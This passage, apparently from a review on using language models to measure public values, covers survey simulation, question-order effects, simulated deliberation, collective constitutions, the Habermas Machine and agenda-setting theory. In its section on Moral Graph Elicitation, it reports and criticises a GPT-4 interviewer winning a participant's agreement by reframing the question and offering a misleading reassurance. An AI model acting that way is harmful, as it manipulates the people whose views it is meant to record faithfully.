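|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first word or letter | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Forced choice of one option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
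| Free text, which the model then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Stated probability for every option | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Larger models gave much steadier answers when they wrote out a choice, but not when researchers read the probabilities of their first word. The letter preferences in the older studies therefore come partly from how researchers collected the answers. However, the answers don't need to agree perfectly, because a persona often doesn't determine how a person would answer. *Survey Response Generation* gives the example of real Americans who called themselves conservative and leaned Republican but voted for Hillary Clinton.

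Asking the model to state a probability for every option matched human answers much better than reading first-word probabilities on some questions, but not on others. In estimates of how groups voted in Germany, the average gap from the human distribution was 22 percentage points smaller for the 2017 election and 30 points smaller for 2025. There was no clear improvement for the 2016 American vote and only a slight one for seven questions about social and cultural change. Those seven questions are the closest to questions of value, so the large gains on German votes, which had nine or ten options, may not carry over to surveys of values.

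In these tests the model stated probabilities for one simulated person at a time. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, also asked a model about whole groups. They took 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 20 times as a member of the group, and separately asked it to state the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

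In 77.3% of the combinations, the stated percentages were closer to the human answers than the 20 single answers were. The two methods differed most in how much disagreement they showed. The standard deviation of the stated distributions was 0.042 too high on average, while that of the 20 single answers was 0.423 too low. Often all 20 answers were identical, because the model kept returning the most likely option. When a group was nearly unanimous, the single answers were sometimes closer, because the stated percentages showed more disagreement than there was.

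Gong and colleagues also found that they could predict about half of the variation in the error in the stated percentages from the wording of the question and the description of the group. Similar attempts to predict the error of the single answers failed. A pollster could therefore know in advance which stated percentages to distrust. The percentages were least accurate for the average views of very conservative groups.

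However, the design favoured stated percentages in two ways. Each persona had only three characteristics, so the 20 answers came from effectively one person. In a simulation with thousands of different personas, some of the disagreement would come from differences between them. The human survey results were also published in March 2023, before the model's training data ended in October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely, but possible, that the training data included summaries of the results. If it did, the summaries would probably have improved the answers to direct requests for percentages more than the answers given in persona.

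In a third approach, the model writes what the persona thinks, and another program turns the text into a rating. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, compared two ways of doing this for a five-point scale. In one, a language model read the text and chose a rating. The other used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. This method compared the text with an example statement for each point on the scale and derived the rating from the similarities.

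Language models chose the intended rating 83 to 87% of the time, compared with 65 to 67% for the embedding method. The variance of their errors was also lower, at 0.21 compared with 0.87. The lower variance doesn't by itself show that language models distort the ratings, since a more accurate rater would be expected to make smaller errors, but the models also erred systematically in one direction. Vera Pichardo treats the lower variance as a sign of distortion, originally on the theory that a model rating its own text isn't an independent judge. However, the result was almost the same when GPT-4o rated text written by Claude.

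The embedding method also reintroduces wording effects at a later stage, through the example statements it uses for comparison. Replacing formal statements with everyday ones raised its accuracy by 29 points, even though the persona and the question stayed the same. For instance, the statement for the lowest point on the satisfaction scale became one about being frustrated and angry the entire time. Someone could shift the published figure by choosing statements that suit a preferred result, and the questionnaire would show no sign of it.

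A newer class of model, called "decision models", normally returns a probability for every option. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of these models, points out that the analyst still has to turn each distribution into one answer per respondent. The analyst therefore still has to choose between counting each persona's most likely answer and averaging the probabilities.

### The order of the questions

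When a model receives a whole questionnaire in a single request, each answer can depend on the earlier questions and the model's answers to them. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) tested this effect with about 1,140 personas and 36 questions about media use. In September 2026, Google's Gemini answered the questionnaire three times in its fixed order and once in a random order that differed for each persona.

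Five of the eight main results shifted significantly when the question order was randomised. The share of personas who used short-form content rose from 33.4% to 60.1%, and the share with a subscription rose from 40.1% to 49.8%. Up to 14% of personas changed a given answer between two runs in the same order, compared with up to 32% when the order was random, so variation between runs can't explain the whole shift. The questions were about habits, which people should be able to report in any order. However, no people answered the randomised version, so its effect on human answers is unknown.

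A shift in itself doesn't make a model unlike people, since people's answers also depend on question order. A sharper test uses a regularity in how people's answers shift. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question" equality, holds that the share of people who give different answers to two yes-or-no questions is the same whichever question comes first. For questions A and B,

q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0

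In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. 50% said Clinton was when they were asked about him first, and 57% when they were asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% first and 60% second. But the share of people who gave different answers for the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Under the QQ equality, these two shares should match. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found the equality held closely across 72 sets of human data. They had derived it from a model in which answering one question changes the state that determines the next answer. The model borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, but the equality does not depend on physics.

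An invented example shows how it can hold while both questions shift. Let A be whether a chatbot should refuse jokes about religion, and B whether it should refuse jokes about politicians. When each comes first, 70% say yes to A and 40% say yes to B. After the first question, one person in five simply repeats the same answer, and the rest answer the second question as if they had heard it alone. For simplicity, assume that the two answers would otherwise be unrelated. Among 1,000 people in each order:

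| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 364 | 304 |
| Yes to A only | 336 | 336 |
| Yes to B only | 96 | 96 |
| No to both | 204 | 264 |
| Total yes to A | 700 | 640 |
| Total yes to B | 460 | 400 |
| Different answers | 432 | 432 |

When A comes second, support for it falls from 70% to 64% and support for B rises from 40% to 46%. But the number of people who give different answers to A and B is 432 in both orders, so q is zero.

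Kang proves that this repetition rule satisfies the equality for any starting percentages, provided the rate of repetition is the same in both orders. A model can therefore satisfy the equality without reasoning as people do. The rule predicts that the order effect grows with the gap between the two questions' starting percentages. In the human data, the effect was almost unrelated to that gap, so people don't seem to follow the rule.

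### What the audit of a model found

Kang ran the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small openly available model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old American surveys, three were copies of old pairs with the names changed, and five were new. For each pair, Kang read the model's probabilities for the answers to the first question, inserted each possible answer into the conversation in turn, and read the probabilities for the answers to the second question. Kang repeated this with the questions in reverse order and, for the pairs with lettered options, also swapped the letters.

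The model violated the equality by more than 2 points on 13 of the 18 pairs. That may not mean it is quite unlike people, because on 17 of the 18 pairs the model was what Kang calls saturated, meaning that it gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points in the test. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent hardly helped, since seven of the eight pairs that Kang retested this way were saturated.

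Saturation makes the test nearly meaningless, because the equality concerns the share of a population that gives two different answers. A model that is certain of every answer behaves like one person, so that share is either 0% or 100% in each order. The equality then either holds trivially or fails by 100 points.

One pair of questions in the audit passed the test trivially. With one question first, the averaged result was 38.7% yes to both and 61.3% no to both. With the other first, it was 100% no to both. No simulated respondent answered yes to one question and no to the other in either order, so q was zero, even though the share answering yes to each question was 39 points lower in the second order.

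The results also depended on which letter was assigned to which option. For another pair, q was −56 points under one assignment and +92 under the other, for an average of +18. Of the 13 pairs with lettered options, four satisfied the equality under one assignment and violated it under the other. A researcher who had used only one assignment would have reported some of these results as findings about question order.

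The audit therefore leaves open whether language models' answers satisfy the equality. It tested one small model, and Kang doesn't generalise from it. Near-unanimous answers are a wider problem, however. Park and colleagues also found them in their "correct answers", and Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Asking the same model repeatedly adds only random variation, so a fairer test would need a mixture of personas who disagree. Even then, violations in opposite directions could cancel in the total, and Kang recommends reporting the parts as well.

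### How a model's own answers steer the next ones

An earlier answer can affect a later one through repetition, as in the invented example. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (November 2026), Armstrong examined how earlier answers affect later ones inside 22 openly available models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, which were activities, foods, animals and social groups. Pairing the questions about each subject in both orders gave 3,600 pairs, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?"

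Armstrong told each model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, then inserted either "Yes" or "No" as its first answer and measured how this changed its second. The two conversations differed only in that word, so it must have caused any change. On average, it shifted the probability of answering "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

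The models did not simply repeat their earlier answers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an earlier yes made a later yes more likely in only 19% of pairs. Some of this effect is sensible, since someone who considers chess a sport may well deny that it is mainly a hobby. Without human answers to the same pairs, we can't tell how much of it is excess sensitivity.

To find the cause, Armstrong compared the model's internal state just after "Yes" with its state just after "No". This state is a long list of numbers that the model's layers pass along and update, and the difference between two such lists can be pictured as a direction in space. The more similar the directions for two questions were, the more the answer to one tended to shift the other toward the same answer. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model.

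The directions for different questions also shared a component. Armstrong ablated it by fixing the model's state along that direction at its average value. This left at most 17% of the effect on the second answer in any model. Ablating a random direction left at least 75%, so the effect seems to depend on this particular direction.

The removal made Gemma-2-27B about 15 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, the standard score for this. Most of the damage came from altering the first token (a word or part of a word) of the text, where many models concentrate their attention. When Armstrong left that token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-trained models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

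Some damage to the answers remained. When asked each question on its own, three of the 19 models switched between yes and no on more than a tenth of the questions, with Qwen3-1.7B switching on 40%. The direction apparently also encodes part of a model's general tendency to say yes, so removing it can replace an order effect with a new error in the answers. Armstrong advises against using the method in practice without testing it on the task in question.

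In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Kang audited, the effect could change sign with the instructions. An earlier yes made a later yes more likely in 12% of pairs when the model was told to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant. This may help explain why Kang's results changed so much between the two sets of instructions. For one pair, q went from −1 point to −100, the largest violation possible.

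Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of having the model generate them, and left the consequences for simulated surveys to later work. In an older study by Park and colleagues, the model generated its own first answer, and the effect of option order on that answer carried over to later ones. The order of the options determined whether text-davinci-003 answered that it was liberal or conservative, and it then rated how much various moral concerns mattered. Its ratings were somewhat closer to those of human liberals when it had answered "liberal" than when it had answered "conservative", although in both cases they were closer still to those of human conservatives.

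Researchers who use commercial models usually can't alter a model's internal state, but they can send each question in a fresh request so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. This also removes the kind of order effects found in people, such as with the 1948 questions about Communist and American reporters.

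## Framing in simulated deliberation and in model-written summaries

In a deliberation, researchers can't isolate each answer in a fresh request, because participants are supposed to be influenced by what they read and hear. Whoever runs the deliberation therefore has more places to introduce a frame, on purpose or by accident.

Suppose the company with the question about religious jokes convenes six simulated adults instead of polling a thousand. Someone writes the briefing, which might open with satire or with attacks on religious minorities. The first speaker picks the considerations that the others respond to. The transcript labels each speaker, perhaps as "participant" or "expert". A model may then summarise the discussion, and the group votes on either the original question or the summary. Each of these steps can frame the issue, and most of them remain if real people take part and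 a model only writes the summary.

### Where simulated participants start

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a simulated deliberation to stand in for a real one. The participants must start with the population's opinions, and they must change their minds because of what the others say. The researchers tested six recent models with reasoning switched off, three from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

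The first condition used 640 Korean personas balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. The personas answered eight questions from two Korean national surveys, on the environment and on the low birth rate. Each question offered two positions in random order, without labels.

The main model, GPT-6-sol, differed from the public by 31 percentage points on average, and the other five models differed by 23 to 31 points. Nearly all the GPT-6-sol personas chose flexible working for parents over higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of the public. The model was also poor at reproducing differences between demographic groups. In 110 comparisons between groups, it got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, and the other 10 were ties.

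The people in the surveys had not seen these two-position questions and had mostly ranked their favourites from longer lists, so the researchers also gave GPT-6-sol the original questionnaire. Its average error hardly changed, but some of its answers changed a lot. The share of personas that put renewable energy technology ahead of recycling technology was 12% with two positions to choose from and 94% with the original list, scored as the survey scores it. Among the people surveyed, it was 51%. We can't say how much of this shift goes beyond what people would show, because nobody gave them the two-position version.

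### Debates in which nobody else speaks

For the second condition, Jang and colleagues put the personas in rooms of six, three on each side of a question. Over three rounds, each agent read the transcript and added two to four sentences. Before the debate and after every round, each agent also chose a position that the others never saw.

The debates looked like deliberation. Two other models, acting as judges, found that agents increasingly replied to specific points that others had made. Depending on the model, 41 to 50% of agents had changed sides by the end. On six of the seven questions where the researchers could fill rooms with equal numbers on each side, the GPT-6-sol agents ended with a clear majority on one side.

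The researchers then ran the same rooms again as monologues, in which each agent still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier statements. Between 39 and 44% of agents still changed sides, and the rooms' final positions were nearly the same as after the debates. On whether the environment should come before economic growth, an average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6-sol agents chose the environment both after debates and after monologues. The largest gap was on whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts, where an average of 2.50 agents chose penalties after debates and 1.95 after monologues. This was the only question on which the personas had been closely divided at the start. For five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues was too small to matter, at less than half an agent per room.

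Other speakers had some influence. Individual rooms differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, by about a third of an agent for GPT-6-sol. But most of the opinion change happened without other speakers, so a change of opinion in a transcript is poor evidence of persuasion. The quality of the discussion is no better as evidence, because rooms in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as rooms in which some did for giving reasons, showing respect and answering others.

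Asking the question again without letting the agents speak changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the rooms roughly balanced. So if other agents weren't causing the shift, much of it seems to have come from each agent's own statements, perhaps in the way that inserting a "yes" into a conversation shifted the next answer in Armstrong's experiments. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol rooms also ended in similar positions whether they started unanimous on either side or evenly split, and they ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey. Jang and colleagues connect this to *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), in which Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's stance whatever their persona.

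### One line about the starting position

Agents in these debates had no record of which side they had chosen in the private survey. When the researchers added a line to the first speaking prompt telling each agent which side it supported, the share that changed sides fell from 48% to zero among GPT-6-sol agents and from 40–49% to 1–15% in the other models. The line reduced switching nearly as much when it named a side that the researchers had assigned.

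This small design choice can change the result. GPT-6-sol's balanced rooms on environmental priority ended 6–0 for the environment without the line and 3–3 with it. Among the Korean public, 68% favoured the environment, equivalent to about four out of six, so neither design matched public opinion.

The text an agent sees when it casts its final vote also affects that vote. In a separate run, the researchers had agents argue an assigned side in an opening statement, and none left that side. Hiding a like-minded agent's statements before the vote made no difference, but when the researchers hid the agent's own statements, 47% ended on the other side. In a larger set of GPT-6-sol rooms, the same step brought the share that changed sides back up to only 14–26%. The researchers don't know the cause. The agent may be keeping its vote consistent with its earlier statements, may have persuaded itself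 by arguing, or may be reading the line about its position as an instruction.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A deliberative poll surveys a sample of citizens, gives them information and time to discuss it, and surveys them again. Before receiving any information, 57.0% of the panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction. That share was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

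These percentages leave out the undecided, who made up 35.8% of the panel at the start and 3.3% at the end. When they are included, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. This suggests that many undecided people chose a side, and that they split in much the same proportions as those who had already decided.

For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of the case for each side, answered again and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction among those who took a side.

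| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologues instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

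The summaries lowered support for resuming construction in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, while the panel's support rose slightly. The debates then moved the models by up to 18 points. All six ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's recommendation. A single comparison can be misleading. After reading the summaries, Qwen was within about two points of the panel, but only because a large drop in its support had offset a large initial error.

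The fall after the summaries doesn't cleanly measure excess sensitivity, because the panel never read them. Jang and colleagues wrote the summaries for the experiment, kept them almost equal in length (339 and 342 Korean characters) and presented them in random order, but one may still be more persuasive than the other. The case for halting opens with Fukushima and ends by saying that the long-term risk outweighs the money already spent, a reply to the other summary's opening point. People who read the same summaries might have shifted somewhat too. Testing this would require giving both summaries to a sample of Koreans.

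Changing the reactors' name also changed the answers. When asked directly, all six models correctly identified the real panel's recommendation to resume, so the researchers repeated the test with an invented plant called Garam to see whether this knowledge had affected the results. No model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away. However, GPT-6-luna's support for resuming before it read anything was 69.5% for the real reactors and 43.2% for Garam. Claude-Haiku-5.5's fell from 51.4% to 34.1%, while Qwen's barely changed. Memory of the real outcome may have raised the original figures, or the name may have had other associations. Either way, a simulation about a famous controversy may give different results from one about an obscure controversy with the same facts.

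Jang and colleagues also tried telling each agent how its real counterpart had answered at the start. This brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because agents took the side they were told their counterpart had taken. When that side differed from the agent's own answer after the summaries, between 88 and 100% of agents ended up on their counterpart's side.

### Who is supposed to have said it

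The study's clearest test of framing changed only the stated source of an argument. Each Shin-Kori agent received an argument against its current position, worded the same way in all four versions. Three versions had a label attributing the argument to the agent's own last turn, an expert who had studied the issue, or another participant in the group, and the fourth had no label. The table gives the percentage of agents that switched to the side the argument supported.

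| | Another participant | Expert | No label | Own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6-luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

For GPT-6-sol, changing only the label made a difference of 74 points. Every model switched answers less often when an argument was attributed to a fellow participant than when it had no stated source. This is a concern for a method that relies on participants listening to one another. The expert label also reduced switching in all six models, though only slightly in GPT-4.1-mini. The lowest switching rates may not reflect persuasion at all, since repeating a question was enough to change between 5 and 30% of answers, depending on the model.

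People also judge arguments partly by their source, and this experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how much more the models do so. But anyone running a simulated deliberation has to label the speakers somehow, and the labels can matter more than the arguments.

### What the simulation may still be good for

Jang and colleagues note that they tested deliberation only in Korea, on three areas of policy and in groups of six. Their debates had none of the expert presentations, question sessions or moderators of the real three-day event, and each Shin-Kori agent had only five personal facts. They also used existing models without further training, so their results don't show whether Leike's proposal to train a model on recordings of people deliberating would work.

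The researchers still see one possible use for simulated deliberation, which is surfacing arguments. GPT-6-sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. An official preparing a real consultation could read the transcripts to find points the briefing missed. For this purpose, the agents must produce arguments that people would recognise, even if they don't represent the public in the right proportions. The researchers couldn't test whether they do, because the benchmarks record only opinions and not the reasons for them.

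### Turning public statements into principles

Mediated elicitation avoids the problem of agents that don't resemble the public, because real people give the views. The risk is instead in the steps that turn those views into a published text.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults for rules that an AI chatbot should follow. Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a model on it.

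The researchers wrote 21 seed statements so that the first participants would have something to vote on. Seven were inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. The set was deliberately varied, with one statement saying that the AI should protect free speech even when content might be harmful, and another that it should prioritise marginalised communities. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own, so the first to arrive read mostly seeds before they wrote anything.

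Huang and colleagues accept that their choice of seed statements was subjective, but think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only early voters were especially likely to see the seeds. Their own pilots give some reason to doubt this. Participants who saw no seeds were confused and proposed statements outside the project's scope, so the examples clearly affected what people wrote. At least four seeds, including one against racist or sexist remarks, also appear word for word among the statements that the researchers merged into the final principles. A constitution described as the public's therefore contains some sentences that the researchers wrote, although the public did vote for them and might have written something similar unprompted.

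The researchers then moderated the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones they considered irrelevant, and rewriting others. They dropped a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because a constitution alone can't give a model the means to do so. This is a sensible engineering reason, but dropping the demand also removed that view from the record of what people wanted.

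To choose among the remaining statements, they sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Here P(agree | group 1) is the estimated probability that a random member of group 1 agrees. Because the two groups' probabilities are multiplied, a statement that either group strongly opposes gets a low score, which protects the smaller group. Multiplying can also rank a less popular statement above a more popular one. Suppose two thirds of participants are in group 1. A statement with 95% support in group 1 and 75% in group 2 has 88% support overall and scores 0.71. A statement with 86% support in group 1 and 85% in group 2 has slightly less support overall but scores 0.73. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the less popular statement would pass. The researchers had set the cut-off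 by keeping the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This rewording turns a standard into a comparison, so a rude reply can satisfy the instruction if the alternative is ruder.

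Participants could vote on statements, pass on them or add new ones, but they had no vote on the finished principles. Huang and colleagues call these steps threats to validity. They had several people do the merging independently and settle disagreements by consensus, changed the wording as little as they could, and published the data. They didn't test how different seeds, cut-offs or phrasings would change the constitution, but they recommend such analyses for future work.

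The model trained on the public's list of principles did as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's list, and it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped, and the public's list put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. These comparisons don't test whether the principles express what the voters meant.

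### A chatbot that writes down people's values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticizes the public constitution because two people can vote for the same vague principle and mean different things by it. The paper proposes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, which defines a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, because attending to them is part of living well. Slogans and political positions don't count as values, so a chatbot interviews people to find the values behind them.

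The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans, who considered how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl thinking about abortion, a parent whose son won't do homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4 asked each participant about choices from their life, then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short instruction to ChatGPT and a list of things to attend to. Participants could ask for changes to the card until they were satisfied.

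A transcript in the paper shows both the reframing and the limits of that check. A participant began by saying that the girl shouldn't have the abortion because it would be murder. After several questions about faith and past decisions, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this for Christians but objected that encouraging people to follow other religions would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users and asked again, and the participant said no. The chatbot then asked whether the card was right for the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value.

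The chatbot obtained agreement by changing the question. Its reassurance was also misleading, because the method is meant to produce values that a model can apply for any user in a similar situation. The card omits the original opinion that ChatGPT should tell the girl not to have an abortion.

Klingefjord and colleagues would say the method is working as intended. They think many conflicts over values are illusory, because people adopt slogans for reasons that opponents could share, and they present this conversation as a success. That may be true of some slogans, but a person who believes that abortion is murder has an opinion about what other people should do, and a card about following one's own faith replaces that opinion with a more tolerant one. If the method removes such opinions by definition, the final agreement about abortion is partly a result of that definition.

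The next step is to arrange the cards in a "moral graph", which records which values people consider wiser in a given context. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone moving from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. The prompts made the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In the story about motivation, the narrator relies on discipline, becomes exhausted and uninspired, and then discovers the power of curiosity. A reader might be just as impressed by a story about a curious but aimless person who discovers discipline. The paper reports no split ballot in which half the participants read the reverse story.

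The final graph had 85 values, 100 links between them and only one small cycle, which the researchers treat as a sign of coherence. However, GPT-4 proposed the links that people voted on, so its own consistency could have produced the same pattern.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position, even where others had voted a different value wiser. Their satisfaction didn't depend on how ideological their first message had been. These are good results for a 15-minute exercise, but they measure whether people approved of a text after a friendly conversation with the model that wrote it. Klingefjord and colleagues call model bias an obvious drawback and say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

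### Statements written to win agreement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave participants the most control over the text. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would agree under ideal conditions of debate. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

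In a typical session, about five people each privately write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants then rank the leading candidates themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the group ranks those, and each person chooses between the winning original and the winning revision.

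The system can reframe a view when the first model drafts the candidate statements or when the second predicts which ones people will like. Participants can rank, criticise and reject only the statements the system shows them. Because the system selects for endorsement, it tends to favour wording that people with different views can all accept, whether or not they understand it in the same way.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator, with training and a bonus for every winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators got no round of criticism, so the comparison covers only first drafts. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside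 judges rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly between machine and human statements on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the two judgments most relevant to framing.

The round of criticism does seem to act as a check. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put work into it, so in a further experiment 50 groups ranked revisions from a system that had read their criticisms alongside revisions from one that hadn't. They ranked the revisions based on their criticisms higher.

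Groups were also less divided after the mediated sessions, but not after people only read one another's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group agreeing and disagreeing with a position, so an 80 to 20 split scores 60 and an even split scores zero. The rise in agreement could mean that the statements helped people see what they shared, or that a well-written text with a particular emphasis moved everybody in the same direction. The researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's views. This suggests that more biased statements did not shift views more than others, but comparing statements could miss an emphasis common to all of them.

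The system's first drafts gave the majority and minority weight in proportion to their size, but its revisions after the criticisms gave the minority more than its share. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, and suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. They also concede that the system assumes people are sincere, and that somebody who uses it repeatedly might learn to manipulate it. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the blog of Communications of the ACM, accepts the 2024 findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, whereas participants in these sessions never spoke to one another.

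Participants would find it harder to check model-written statements in larger groups. Tessler and Evans warn that a system seeking the endorsement of thousands might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily verify a summary of 1,000 opinions. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level. But each opinion would pass through three model-written statements, and its author would directly control the wording of only the first.

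## How an agenda-setter could steer the result

People who vote on a list of statements or options have no say over what isn't on it. Political theorists call whoever draws up the list the agenda-setter. When language models are used to measure public values, the agenda-setter is whoever chooses the issues, wordings, options, background text and model settings, which may be a company, a campaign or a single researcher. Theorists worked out in the 1970s how much power an agenda-setter has over a vote. An agenda-setter has some of the same power over a published percentage, and language models add to it by making questions very cheap to try out.

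### A proposal and its fallback

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official who wants the largest budget that a majority of voters will approve. The official proposes one figure, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a level set by law, such as last year's budget or zero.

Suppose a town has three voters, whose ideal school budgets are $60 million, $100 million and $140 million, and each prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to their ideal. If the fallback is $80 million, the middle voter will accept anything up to $120 million, so the official proposes $120 million and wins by two votes to one. If the fallback is zero, the middle voter will accept up to $200 million, and that passes too. All three voters would rather have $140 million than $200 million, but nobody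 offers them $140 million. With preferences like these, the largest budget that can pass is

2 × (middle voter's ideal) − fallback

as long as the fallback is below the middle voter's ideal. Above that point, no increase can pass.

The official therefore gains from a bad fallback. Romer and Rosenthal pointed to Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a limit based on what the district had spent in 1916. In many districts the limit was zero, so every year voters had to choose between the board's budget and no budget. The theory predicts that these districts would spend more than similar ones with a higher limit. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing a test of this prediction when they published.

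### The order of the votes

Suppose three people have to decide which jokes about religion a chatbot should refuse to write. One of them wants the same rule for every religion, and would rather the chatbot refuse all such jokes than protect only minorities.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Refuse all | Refuse those about minorities | Refuse none |
| Person 2 | Refuse none | Refuse all | Refuse those about minorities |
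| Person 3 | Refuse those about minorities | Refuse none | Refuse all |

Majorities of two to one prefer refusing all the jokes to refusing only those about minorities, refusing only those about minorities to refusing none, and refusing none to refusing all. Each option therefore loses to one of the others. If a chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can get any of the three results by choosing which option to hold back.

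McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that such cycles are almost unavoidable when a decision has two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend and on whom. A chair who knows everybody's preferences can then nearly always find a series of votes that leads from any policy to any other, even to one that everybody likes less than some available alternative. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to more general preferences.

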